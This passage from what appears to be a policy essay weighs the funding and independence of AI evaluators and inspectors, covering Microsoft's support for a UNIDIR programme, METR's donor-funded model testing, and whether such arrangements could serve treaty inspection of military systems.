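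Seven European governments fund UNIDIR's wider programme on security and technology alongside Microsoft, so it easily meets a minimum number of donors. Whether it meets the cap depends on Microsoft's share of the funding for both the roundtable and the whole programme. The arrangement looks acceptable for research and discussion if UNIDIR chooses the speakers and discloses the amounts, but it would not be acceptable if the roundtable started to choose which military systems inspectors should examine.

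Non-profit evaluators now also work inside AI companies, testing models and safety measures. METR, one of the best known, has said that it relies on donations and does not charge AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It is less clear who pays for all the newer placements. An evaluator paid by the company may worry about losing the contract, and one funded by donors may also have a conflict of interest if the donors' wealth depends on the company or one of its competitors.

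METR's approach would suit testing inspection tools on civilian computers, where a company can agree to let outsiders in. Free access is a weaker guarantee at a military site, because a defence ministry that dislikes the results can end it. A treaty would have to give inspectors a right of access as well as a salary, and a foundation can't provide that right or the security clearances inspectors may need.
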